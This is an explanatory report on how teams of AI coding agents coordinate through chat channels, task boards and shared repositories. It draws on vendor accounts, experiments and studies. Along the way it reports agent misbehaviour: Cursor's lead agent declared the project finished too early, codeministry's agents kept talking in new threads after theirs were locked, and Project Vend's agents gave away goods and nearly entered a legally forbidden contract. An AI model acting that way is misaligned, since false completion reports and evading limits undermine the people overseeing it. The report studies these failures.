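Slack (2026) says it launched Slack Code in August 2026 because some jobs are too big for a thread. A coding agent, for example, may have to write a change, show a prototype and revise it several times. When someone tags a coding agent in a conversation, the agent opens a new channel for the job and carries the context over. Constantin (2026) reports in *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel* that the channel has separate tabs for the discussion, the agent's plan, the code changes and a live preview. When the task ends, the channel archives itself and leaves a searchable record.

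Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal and into the group chat*, describes a demonstration by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Someone reported a broken feature in a channel. Devin investigated, opened a pull request and tagged the person responsible for that code. A designer then posted a design file in a new channel, and Devin used it without starting again. It then posted screenshots and a recording to show that the feature worked.

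Cognition says its sales staff report many of its bugs this way, and Slack's interim chief executive says such reports often didn't reach a product manager before. This is a good argument for chat. The college staff who edit room changes would never open a dashboard for agents, but they might well complain in a channel that the schedule is out of date.

Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer* says people in the channel can review and approve changes before they ship. Slack's developer guide, *Agent design*, says agents should get explicit confirmation before they create, send or delete anything with real consequences. The agent should show what it plans to do and let the person approve, change or reject it. Slack also warns against asking too often, because people who have to confirm everything learn to click without reading. At Cognition, a person still approves every merge, though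 Jeff Wang, one of its executives, suspects that changes may go through automatically within a year.

Wang also told reporters that the number of pull requests Cognition merges had risen tenfold in a few months, while its headcount had grown by about 40%. That would be roughly seven times as many per employee. But this is a vendor's claim about its own company, and a count of merged pull requests doesn't measure their size or quality. It also doesn't separate the effect of the shared channel from that of better models or of running more agents at once.

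Critics of the product expect a lot of plausible but poor code once anyone in a company can use a coding agent. Slack's executives reply that working in public prevents this, because colleagues can see and catch bad work. Colleagues need time to look, though, and Wang says engineers may soon each be running dozens of agents.

The design of Slack Code also partly supports the case for an environment built for agents. Salesforce says the new channels handle agents' work at a scale that threads and public channels can't. Slack tells developers to put code changes, previews and documents in a separate panel with clear names, and to keep messages for questions, decisions and short updates. Each task gets one channel, and the agent returns to it if the task reopens. This provides much of the order of a purpose-built record inside a program that people already have open. For one agent working with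 several people, this looks like a sensible compromise. Slack says less about how agents should hand work to each other, and describes those patterns as still being defined.

### Agents that answer one another without end

A message raises an event, and an agent's reply is also a message, so two agents that answer everything they receive can keep thanking each other until somebody stops them. The problem is worse in larger groups. If one of seven agents posts and the other six each reply, that makes six new messages. If every agent then replies separately to each message from the others, the next round adds 36 messages and the one after that adds 216.

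The exchange dies out only if each message gets fewer than one reply on average. If six agents read each message and each replies with probability p, a message gets 6p replies on average, so p has to stay below one in six. Even if every agent ignored three out of four messages, each message would still get 1.5 replies on average, which would keep the channel busy.

For this reason, some developers make their agents ignore most messages by default. Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, changed its Slack connection in November 2025 so that an agent in a channel replies only when someone mentions it. Agno's *Control Slack bot engagement with mention-only replies by default* (2025) says the change is meant to reduce noise. Developers can still let an agent answer every message, but Agno advises this only in channels set aside for bots.

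Agents that respond only to people can't coordinate in a channel, so in July 2026 Agno added a setting that lets an agent answer other agents too. Agno's *Let Slack agents talk to each other* (2026) argues that handoffs can then take place where the team already works instead of behind a separate system. The example in Agno's *Let One Slack App Address Another* turns the setting on for only one of two agents. A coordinator can ask a researcher for something, but the coordinator ignores messages from bots, so the researcher's answer can't trigger it again and start a loop between the two. The coordinator therefore won't act on the answer until something else prompts it, often a person.

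In *It turns out the hardest part of live multi-agent dev teams is...*, the practitioner codeministry describes trying the more ambitious arrangement, in which agents could all read and interrupt one another. Seven agents shared one channel on Discord, a group chat program. Each took a phase of software development, such as design, testing or release, and together they had to build a fairly complex program.

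Every message made the other agents stop work, read it and consider whether it was meant for them. Several then posted their reasoning, which interrupted everyone again, and within minutes the agents were mostly discussing whether to talk. Some recognized the problem and asked for help. At one agent's request, codeministry locked their threads, but the agents continued in the main channel or opened new threads.

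The first remedy was a written rule, enforced by the planning agent, that an agent must never respond unless someone mentioned it by name. This made things much worse. Agents posted that they were staying silent because nobody had mentioned them. The planning agent called this a violation, the offender apologized, and the apology set off another round.

codeministry then changed the connecting software so that it passed a message to an agent only if the message mentioned that agent. Now the agents stopped interrupting one another's work and made some progress. But they still knew the rule, and they policed it. An agent that someone had mentioned might answer and then complain that a colleague was taking too long, or congratulate itself on following the rule. The filter might have worked better if codeministry had also removed the rule from the agents' instructions, but the trial ended without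 that test.

A later test showed some of the benefit that supporters hope for. The agents built a web page meant to hide an email address from spam bots, but the builder disguised only the visible text and left the address readable in the link behind it. The planning agent spotted this, sent the work back and told the testing agent to watch for it. codeministry thinks a single agent would probably have caught the mistake too. All this is one person's experiment with one agent program, so it can't show how common such loops are, but it does show that agents told to be quiet may start discussing that instruction.

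Anthropic has tried to improve the agent's judgment instead. Claude Tag originally used a small classifier that judged from each message alone whether Claude should act. If one engineer posted a theory about a bug and another posted evidence for it, Claude did nothing because neither message asked for anything. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) explains that Claude now considers the whole channel and chooses whether to reply briefly, start deeper work in a thread, pass the message to work already under way, or say nothing. In the bug example, it would start investigating the theory.

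If Claude repeatedly finds it has nothing to add in a channel, it stops following the channel until someone mentions it. Members can also turn off unprompted replies or tell Claude in plain words to answer only when mentioned. Anthropic says that, by its own grading, Claude has become roughly 30% better at judging when to respond. These measures deal mainly with one agent among people, whereas codeministry had seven agents triggering one another.

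Other remedies make each message less disruptive without trying to change the agents' judgment. Slack tells developers to keep an agent's replies in threads and to combine related notifications, so that five updates arrive as one message. codeministry suggests a read-only stream where agents could follow one another's work without having to reply. Another suggestion is a formal handoff that hides unfinished work until it is ready for review. That would probably reduce the number of messages in the channel, but codeministry points out that it would also remove the reason for putting the agents in a shared space, since they could no longer correct one another's work in progress.

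## The case for using a team's task board as the common record

Agents can share a job without messaging each other. In the schedule case, the researcher could describe the fault in a ticket, which is a single task on the team's issue tracker. The fixer could take the ticket, change the build script and link its pull request in the ticket, and the tester could start from that link. Because no agent replies to another, they can't get stuck in the kind of loop that codeministry's seven agents did.

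This middle course relies on the issue tracker and the repository, which software teams already have. The issue tracker lists the tasks, and the repository stores the team's shared code. Version control software, usually Git, manages the repository. It keeps every earlier version and lets each agent work in its own copy. When an agent sends back its changes, Git combines them with everyone else's, or reports a conflict if someone else has changed the same lines. Many teams also run tests automatically on each change.

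People already read both tools, so using them avoids the complaint that a purpose-built log is one more screen to watch. Both also store the current state of the work, as such a log does.

### How Symphony runs a board

OpenAI published a system of this kind, called Symphony, in April 2026. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock explain in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (2026) that it grew out of a shortage of human attention. Their team had decided that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would write every line of one project. Each engineer opened a few Codex sessions, assigned tasks, checked the results and corrected the agents. Most could manage three to five sessions at a time. With more than that, they forgot which session was doing what, and productivity fell.

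The team then let agents take their work from its board in Linear, a commercial issue tracker. Symphony is essentially a written specification that others can use to build their own version. With the default settings, it works like this:

1. Every 30 seconds, Symphony reads the board and looks for tickets marked "Todo" or "In Progress" that no agent has taken. It skips a "Todo" ticket if another ticket that has to come first is unfinished.
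2. It sorts the tickets by priority and then by age, and starts agents until ten are running. Symphony keeps the list of claims itself and is the only program that hands out work, so two agents can't receive the same ticket.
3. It creates a separate working directory for each ticket and runs the agent there.
4. The agent receives the ticket along with the team's standing instructions, which the team stores beside its code. It does the work, comments on the ticket, links any pull request and updates the ticket's state.
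5. If an agent shows no activity for five minutes, Symphony stops it and schedules another attempt. The first retry after a failure comes 10 seconds later, and the wait doubles each time up to a limit of five minutes.
6. A successful run can end with the ticket in a state such as "Human Review". Symphony starts no agent on a ticket in that state, and a person examines the result.

Kotliarskyi and colleagues describe the board as a state machine, in which each ticket is always in one of a fixed set of states and its state determines what can happen next. People can stop an agent simply by moving its ticket out of the active states, and Symphony ends the run at its next check. If Symphony crashes, it can recover without a database of its own, because the board and the working directories show what remains to be done.

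Agents can also add to the board. An engineer might ask one to study the code and the team's documents and propose a plan. Once the engineer accepts the plan, the agent divides it into tickets and marks which tickets depend on others. In one case, agents upgraded the React library only after other agents had finished moving the project to the build tool Vite. An agent that notices a problem outside its task opens a new ticket, and people decide later whether to schedule it. In the schedule case, the researcher could open a ticket for the exam timetable without having to guess which agent needed the information.

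Dependencies between tickets need care, though, because a ticket in "Human Review" still counts as unfinished, and any ticket that depends on it has to wait for a person. If the tester's ticket depended on the fixer's, the tester would start only after the team had accepted the repair, which defeats the purpose of the test. It would be better to put the repair and the test in one ticket.

Human review also slows long chains of tickets. Suppose five tickets must be done in order, and each takes an agent 20 minutes and then waits four hours for review. The chain takes 21 hours and 40 minutes, but agents work for only 1 hour and 40 minutes of that. Symphony frees engineers from watching sessions, but their reviews can still delay the work.

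Kotliarskyi and colleagues also acknowledge that once they assigned whole tickets, they could no longer steer an agent in the middle of a task, and some results missed the goal completely. They responded by improving the tests and documentation so that agents would do better next time. They still use interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and for work that needs strong judgment.

The team also found that they shouldn't prescribe an agent's every step. In early versions, Codex only wrote the code for a ticket, and fixed software handled everything else. The team later gave agents a goal and more tools, which let them answer reviewers' comments or open several pull requests for one ticket. The board works better for recording where each task stands than for prescribing the steps to complete it.

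### A sixfold rise in merged changes

According to Kotliarskyi and colleagues, merged pull requests rose by 500% on some OpenAI teams in the first three weeks. An increase of that size would take a team from 10 merges a week to 60.

They don't say how many teams saw this rise, what the other teams saw, or how many pull requests each team merged before and after. They also don't compare these teams with similar ones that kept running sessions by hand. A team could clear a backlog of small jobs in three weeks, but that is too short a period to show whether the pace lasted or whether the new code caused trouble later. One ticket can produce several pull requests, so the count can rise faster than the number of finished tasks.

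As with Cognition's tenfold rise, even an accurate count of merges wouldn't measure value. Kotliarskyi and colleagues call pull requests a means to an end and say they were wrong to organize their system around them. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a change got merged. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

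Codex may also get easier work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that Codex's pull requests merge faster and attract fewer comments than other agents' do, and suggests that people may use Codex more for simple, well-defined tasks. A team's merge count can rise because its agents accomplish more, because they take on smaller jobs, or because reviewers look less closely.

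OpenAI's account better supports the narrower claim that the board makes work easier to start. A product manager and a designer now request features directly and get back a video of the feature working, without opening the repository. One engineer made three significant changes from his phone in a cabin with a poor internet connection, though someone still has to decide whether changes made this way are good.

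### Whether human review keeps pace

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to review at a medium-sized software company after its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mostly used Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents. The study therefore doesn't test Symphony, but it shows what can happen at review, the stage where Symphony leaves its results.

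| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving pull requests without comment. If the 89% in the table also held in early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review then. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

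Review also slowed for merged pull requests that received a written human review. Before the surge, nine in ten of these were finished within about 63 hours. The time needed to finish the same share peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The added pull requests were larger and included more features and bug fixes, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work to reach the target. The researchers still caution that their checks "do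 not show the value of the added code".

If doubling each reviewer's load did this, a sixfold rise with the same reviewers would be much harder to handle. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't report how much time their engineers spend on review or how many changes they reject.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more mixed results from 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI. The rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference. If "fleet operators" means people who run many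 agents at once, the contributors most like Symphony's users get the least review.

### Cursor's agents and their locks

Two companies report that they have gone further and let agents work in a shared repository for days or weeks. The first report, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes trials in early 2026 at Cursor, which makes a code editor.

Cursor first had agents with equal roles coordinate through a shared file. Each agent read what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Cursor put a lock on the file to prevent two agents from claiming the same task, as Claude Code does with its task list. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because most were waiting for it.

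Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but with nobody in charge, the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts of the project. No lock could solve this, because a shared record can show that a difficult task is open but doesn't make any agent take responsibility for it.

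Cursor gave the agents different roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) compares this to how Claude Code uses subagents.

Cursor took several attempts to get the roles right. Lin recalls in *Towards self-driving codebases* that one version could move only as fast as its slowest worker. In another, a single agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged all the work, and it began to stop at random and declare the project finished too early. The final design had a main planner that could hand parts of the project to subplanners, and it no longer needed the judge. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

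In Cursor's final design, workers never talk to one another. Each works in its own copy of the repository and sends one report to the planner that requested the task, including any concerns or departures from the plan. The agents share code through the repository, but workers still report to a lead agent by message. Cursor's experience therefore supports combining a shared repository with a hierarchy, and is evidence against the idea that equal agents can coordinate through a shared record alone.

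The agents spent about a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code. At the peak, they made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. So Cursor tolerated a small, steady number of errors, and it suggests a final cleanup before release. The browser ran, but Cursor never meant it for outside use and later admitted that it fell far short of polished software.

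### When Git itself became the limit

Cursor later returned to the problem with a redesigned system. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes a test in which the old and new systems each had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet, and they didn't know that Cursor would grade the result with a hidden set of millions of database queries.

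With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace. It also had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and Cursor had to pause it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and answered 80% of the hidden queries correctly. Choosing by number of commits would have meant choosing the wrong system, which is a good reason to be careful with OpenAI's count of merged pull requests.

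With another combination of models, both systems eventually passed the whole test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. Both used the same models and had the same time limit, so the comparison is fairer than most. But Cursor changed many things at once, so the test can't show which change helped most.

One change was to replace Git, whose simple locks work for one developer but not for hundreds of agents. Cursor wrote its own version control software, which peaked at about 1,000 commits per second. A neutral agent now resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. If a file grows so large that agents keep making conflicting changes to it, the system blocks new changes until another agent has split it up. At this scale, Cursor ended up with an environment built for agents, which a team with ten agents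 is unlikely to need.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In Anthropic's trial, described in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a compiler using ordinary Git, with no lead agent. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

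Each agent worked in its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, it added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. Git rejects an update from a copy that has fallen behind, so if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to fetch the latest version. It would then find the first agent's file and choose another task. An agent that finished a task merged its work with everyone else's, sent it to the shared repository and deleted its claim. Then a new session started with an empty context window.

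Locks had failed at Cursor, where all the agents waited for the same file. Carlini's agents claimed each task in a separate file, so a forgotten claim would block only one task. This probably explains part of the difference in results, though Carlini also used fewer agents and a newer model. Merge conflicts were still frequent, but the agents usually resolved them.

The claims worked well when the job could be split into separate pieces. When hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could choose a different one. But building the Linux kernel was a single large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so the extra agents didn't help.

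Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files weren't the problem. If it failed, the test could narrow the search by recompiling some of them with GCC. The agents now found different bugs in different files, so they could work in parallel again. A board can prevent two agents from taking the same ticket, but somebody first has to divide the work into tickets that don't overlap.

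Carlini spent most of his effort on tests. He warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter checks on every change. The finished compiler still produced slower code than GCC does with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed, but thought that such tools make human design and stewardship more important. Carlini was uneasy about people deploying software they have never personally checked.

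### What a ticket leaves out

A ticket marked "Done" shows that a task is finished, but not why the agent did it that way. In the schedule case, the fixer might choose a crude patch because the college will replace the build script next month. If nobody writes that down, the next agent may see only bad code and spend an hour improving it. The fixer can explain its choice in a comment, but it can also change the ticket's state without adding one.

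The companies had to keep this kind of knowledge elsewhere. Cursor's planners sometimes made different design decisions, which led to conflicts over the same files. Cursor now has agents record such decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision has to link to the document. Its agents also keep a short guide to anything that surprised them, and every new agent receives the guide's index page. Carlini told his agents to keep notes on their progress, and agents stuck on a bug often listed the fixes that had already failed. At OpenAI, the board lists what needs doing, but some of the reasons are still in people's conversations, so agents that plan work can consult Slack and the company's documents as well as the code.

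The approach also depends on features of software that most other work lacks. Git can detect when two programmers change the same line, and a test can show that a repair has broken something else. Suppose two agents edit a college's admissions policy. One changes the application deadline on page 2, and the other writes instructions on page 9 based on the old date. The edits touch different lines, so they merge without a conflict, and there is no test to catch the outdated date.

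Outside software development, a board can still show who has a task and keep two agents from doing it twice. Symphony handles some research tasks that never touch the code. But if no test can check the result, "Done" means only that the agent considers the work finished. Human reviewers must then do all the checking, and those at the company He and colleagues studied were already struggling to keep up.

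## What goes wrong when results are passed on

Suppose the college repairs its course schedule but the exam timetable stays broken. The lead agent may have left the researcher's warning out of the tester's instructions, or the tester may have read the warning and ignored it. A better channel could have delivered the warning, but it couldn't have made the tester act on it. So whether a team gains by moving its agents to a log, a chat channel or a task board depends partly on how often agents lack a finding and how often they have it but misuse it.

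### Fourteen kinds of failure

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published a widely used count of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. They studied seven frameworks (software packages for building teams of agents) on more than 200 tasks. Six experts read the traces, which record what each agent wrote and did. They drew their categories from the traces instead of starting with a fixed list, and refined the categories until they mostly agreed on how to label each trace. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

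Cemri and colleagues also built a language-model judge to label more traces. According to *ToMAS* (2026), the public collection held 1,642 labeled traces in August 2026, from teams running on models including GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama.

The experts found 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives these shares:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
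|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | An agent disobeys the task description, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | A conversation starts over; an agent doesn't ask for clarification or ignores another agent's input |
| Verification | 21.3% | Agents check the result badly |

The middle category concerns communication, but a better channel wouldn't prevent all of its 37%, because it includes cases where an agent receives another agent's reply and ignores it. Cemri and colleagues also count lost conversation history under specification, although it is a fault in how the software keeps messages. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the channel.

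It can't be used to rank channels either, because the agents in each of these teams shared a workspace and an orchestrator, the program that directs them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) instead examines agents that keep their information private and answer to different people, as two companies' agents might. Lost history and repeated steps are no longer on the list of failures, because each agent has its own context. Failing to ask for clarification is a more serious problem, and some failures are new, such as never discovering what another agent can do. Agents ignore each other's contributions in both settings, which suggests that the setting isn't the main cause.

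The channel clearly causes some failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined the errors of AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first lists the agents it wants in a set format. With a small Qwen 2.5 model, format errors made up 53% of the failures on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and 57% on MATH, and in those cases the team never produced an answer. This counts against the labeled entries and required fields that supporters of purpose-built environments want, at least when the agents run on small models, because a loosely worded chat post can't fail this way.

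A finding can also do harm when it is passed on unchanged. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which each agent built on the previous agent's work. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and the team still gave a confident probability. In another case, the agents criticized one another's forecasts, and pressure to agree led them to drop a correct minority view. Zou, a researcher quoted in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, has found that groups of agents look for a compromise even when they all know which agent is the expert.

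Many failures have several of these causes at once. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows a failed run to have more than one label. The paper covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often the same faults occur in runs that succeed.

### Silo-Bench and the divided data

Reading traces after the fact depends heavily on the reader's judgment. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. They gave each agent in a team an equal share of the data and asked every agent for an answer that depended on all of it. On the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent could collect everyone's partial results. On the middle level, such as computing a running total, each agent mainly needed its neighbors' results. The hardest tasks, such as sorting all the data, could require every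 agent to hear from every other.

The 30 tasks went to teams of between 2 and 100 agents, which communicated by direct message, by broadcast to the whole team, or through shared files. Each team ran on one of three openly available models. Over 1,620 runs, the success rates were low:

| Model | Direct messages | Broadcast | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
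| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

The model mattered more than the route. DeepSeek did better with its worst route than either of the other models did with its best. Shared files did worse than direct messages with all three models. Liu and colleagues write that files also did consistently worse than broadcasting, but their figures show this only for DeepSeek. The files had none of the aids that a purpose-built environment can offer, such as typed entries or a task queue, so the result applies to plain shared storage.

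Dividing the data in itself lowered success rates. On the easiest tasks, a single GPT-OSS agent given all the data meant for a team of two succeeded 96.7% of the time, while the two-agent team succeeded 82.0% of the time. On the hardest tasks, with enough data for 50 agents, the single agent succeeded 26.7% of the time and the 50-agent team never did. Agents often sent their results to one collector without being told to. This worked well for finding the largest number, but it hurt performance on the hardest tasks because the collector couldn't handle everyone's data.

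Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are good at exchanging information and bad at combining it. Their evidence supports this only in part. They sorted about 300 runs, half of them successful, into overlapping types of failure:

- In 37.2% of the runs, agents answered before they had gathered enough. One agent heard from 28 of 100 colleagues and submitted 208, when the right answer was 114.
- In 29.9%, the agents didn't settle on one answer. A team of 100 gave 12 different answers to the same question.
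- In 28.6%, an agent had received all the data and still calculated wrongly, for example giving 619 instead of 620.

Only the miscalculations show agents failing to combine information they had. Liu and colleagues also take the gap between DeepSeek's score for partly correct answers (88.0%) and its success rate (62.0%) on the easiest tasks as evidence that the agents held nearly all the information. But the partial score on those tasks counts agents whose answers were close to correct, and a total can be close even if it leaves out another agent's number.

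The most common failure, answering too early, comes partly from the channel and partly from how the agent used it. The agent could have asked the other 72 colleagues but didn't. However, a chat channel doesn't show who has yet to post. A record that displayed "28 of 100 parts received" would have made the gap hard to miss, and software could block an answer until all the parts were in.

None of the three models was the strongest available when the paper appeared, so current models may do better. Better models also weaken the reason for using a team, since *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that the advantage of several agents over one shrank as the models improved.

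### Decisions that nobody writes down

Agents can also fail to report a decision because they don't notice they have made it. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, the maker of Devin, makes this problem central to his case against teams of agents. He imagines a request to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. A lead agent gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that doesn't move as it should, and the lead agent has to combine the two into a game.

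Sending both subagents the original request would help, but they could still choose clashing styles because neither can see what the other is doing. Every action involves such decisions, which a summary of the action usually leaves out. Yan therefore wanted agents to share their full traces, and advised developers to rule out by default any design in which agents act without knowing what the others have decided. The simplest design that follows this rule is a single agent that does everything in order. For jobs too long for its context window, Yan suggested using a separate model to condense the history into key events and decisions, though he warned that this is hard to get right.

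The same thing could happen in the schedule case. The fixer might add the missing file to the build script's list, so that every change produces a new PDF, or it might have the script rebuild the PDF every night. The tester, who knows only that "the PDF must update when a room changes", writes a test that edits a room and looks for a new PDF one minute later. A nightly rebuild fails that test, though both agents followed their instructions. A shared log would prevent the clash only if the fixer realized that the timing of the rebuild was a decision worth recording.

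Yan (2026) has since revised his position in *Multi-Agents*. He still advises against letting several agents make changes in parallel, but reports that a narrower arrangement works, in which one agent makes all the changes and the others contribute advice or criticism. He attributes this to newer models being better at summarizing their information for another agent.

At Cognition, a second agent reviews the code that Devin writes. It finds two bugs per pull request on average, and Cognition rates about 58% of them as severe. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and Yan doesn't say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms. The review works best when the reviewer starts with none of the coder's context, although Yan had earlier advised sharing everything. A reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions can question a bad one, such as a user's request for an insecure design.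 It also has less to read, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context fills up. The coder then has to use what it knows of the user's wishes to decide which comments to act on. Otherwise the two agents may get stuck in a loop or do work nobody asked for.

Cognition also tried letting a small, cheap model consult a stronger one. Passing on the small model's full context worked better than passing on a selection, because the small model couldn't predict what the stronger one would need. It also often misjudged when to consult the stronger model. The arrangement worked well between two strong models.

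These results suggest that how much agents should share depends on their jobs. An agent needs to know the decisions behind another's work if it acts on that work, but it may do better without them if it is checking the work. Salemi and colleagues followed the same reasoning when they kept their helpers from reading one another's replies.

Larger jobs are still difficult. Devin can now manage other Devins by dividing a task among them, but it tends to act as if its subagents had the same information it has. Subagents don't normally pass on discoveries that other agents need, which Yan attributes to training that never required it. Cognition had to work on each of these problems separately and hasn't solved them. Yan describes all the remaining open problems as "communication problems". He is excited by the compiler and browser that large groups of agents built, but points out that most software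 has no such simple test of success.

### Five retellings

jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025) compares the loss between agents to the telephone game, in which players whisper a sentence down a line and it comes out changed at the end. Some invented numbers show how quickly small losses add up. Suppose a finding passes through five retellings, and each keeps a needed detail with probability 0.95. The detail survives all five with probability

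0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so the last agent lacks it almost one time in four. If that agent needs ten such details, and each survives or disappears independently of the rest, it receives all ten only about 8% of the time. Real losses are less regular than this. A sender that understands the next agent's job will keep what matters, and the receiver can go back and ask.

If the agent that made the finding writes it in a common record, the other five can read the original, and each one that opens the entry gets the detail with probability 0.95. But all five depend on that entry, so if it is false, it misleads them all. In the chain, a false statement that enters at the fourth retelling misleads only the last two agents, and the others still have the correct version to compare it with.

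By the time somebody corrects a record in one place, other agents may have acted on the false entry. The CALM theorem, which Meiklejohn brought into the discussion of agents, explains why withdrawing a fact is harder than adding one. Suppose several agents look for scripts that have the same fault as the course schedule. Each adds the scripts it finds to a list, and the final list is the same whatever order the entries arrive in. An agent can start repairing any script on the list without waiting, because no later entry will remove it.

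A single new discovery can overturn the statement "no other script has the fault", so an agent can't rely on it until every other agent has finished looking. The agents have to coordinate to find out when that is, and some of the teams in *Silo-Bench* went wrong at this point. If an agent has heard from 28 of 100 other agents and the largest number so far is 93, it can safely report that the maximum is at least 93, but not yet that it is exactly 93.

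The theorem is only an analogy for language-model agents, because it applies to programs that follow fixed rules, and an agent may write something different depending on what it read first. The theorem also doesn't help with false entries. A false entry that nobody can remove stays in the log along with its correction, and a reader may find only the false entry.

### A manager and a shopkeeper in Slack

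In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, lost money and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel made for the two of them.

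Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But when Claudius asked for permission to treat a customer leniently, Seymour agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, both of which give up all the income from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. The two agents also kept replying to each other, sometimes through the night, about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions.

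Seymour received the requests and approved them, so lost messages don't explain any of this. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead, and a staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law forbids it. Cognition's reviewer can also run on the same model as the coder, but it still finds bugs. One likely reason is that the reviewer starts from the code, while Seymour started from Claudius's account of what a customer wanted.

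The shop did much better in the second phase, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic had moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, but it had also changed the tools and the instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone. Anthropic attributes much of it to new procedures, which required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also thinks the manager may have been a hindrance. A third agent, which designed custom merchandise, was more useful, partly because its job hardly overlapped with Claudius's.

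### A village of agents

AI Village has run agents in a group chat every weekday since April 2025. The AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do, set it up to see how models from several companies handle open-ended goals. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that standard tests leave out such goals. Each agent has its own computer, and they also use email and Google Docs. The Village began with four agents and had 27 when Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

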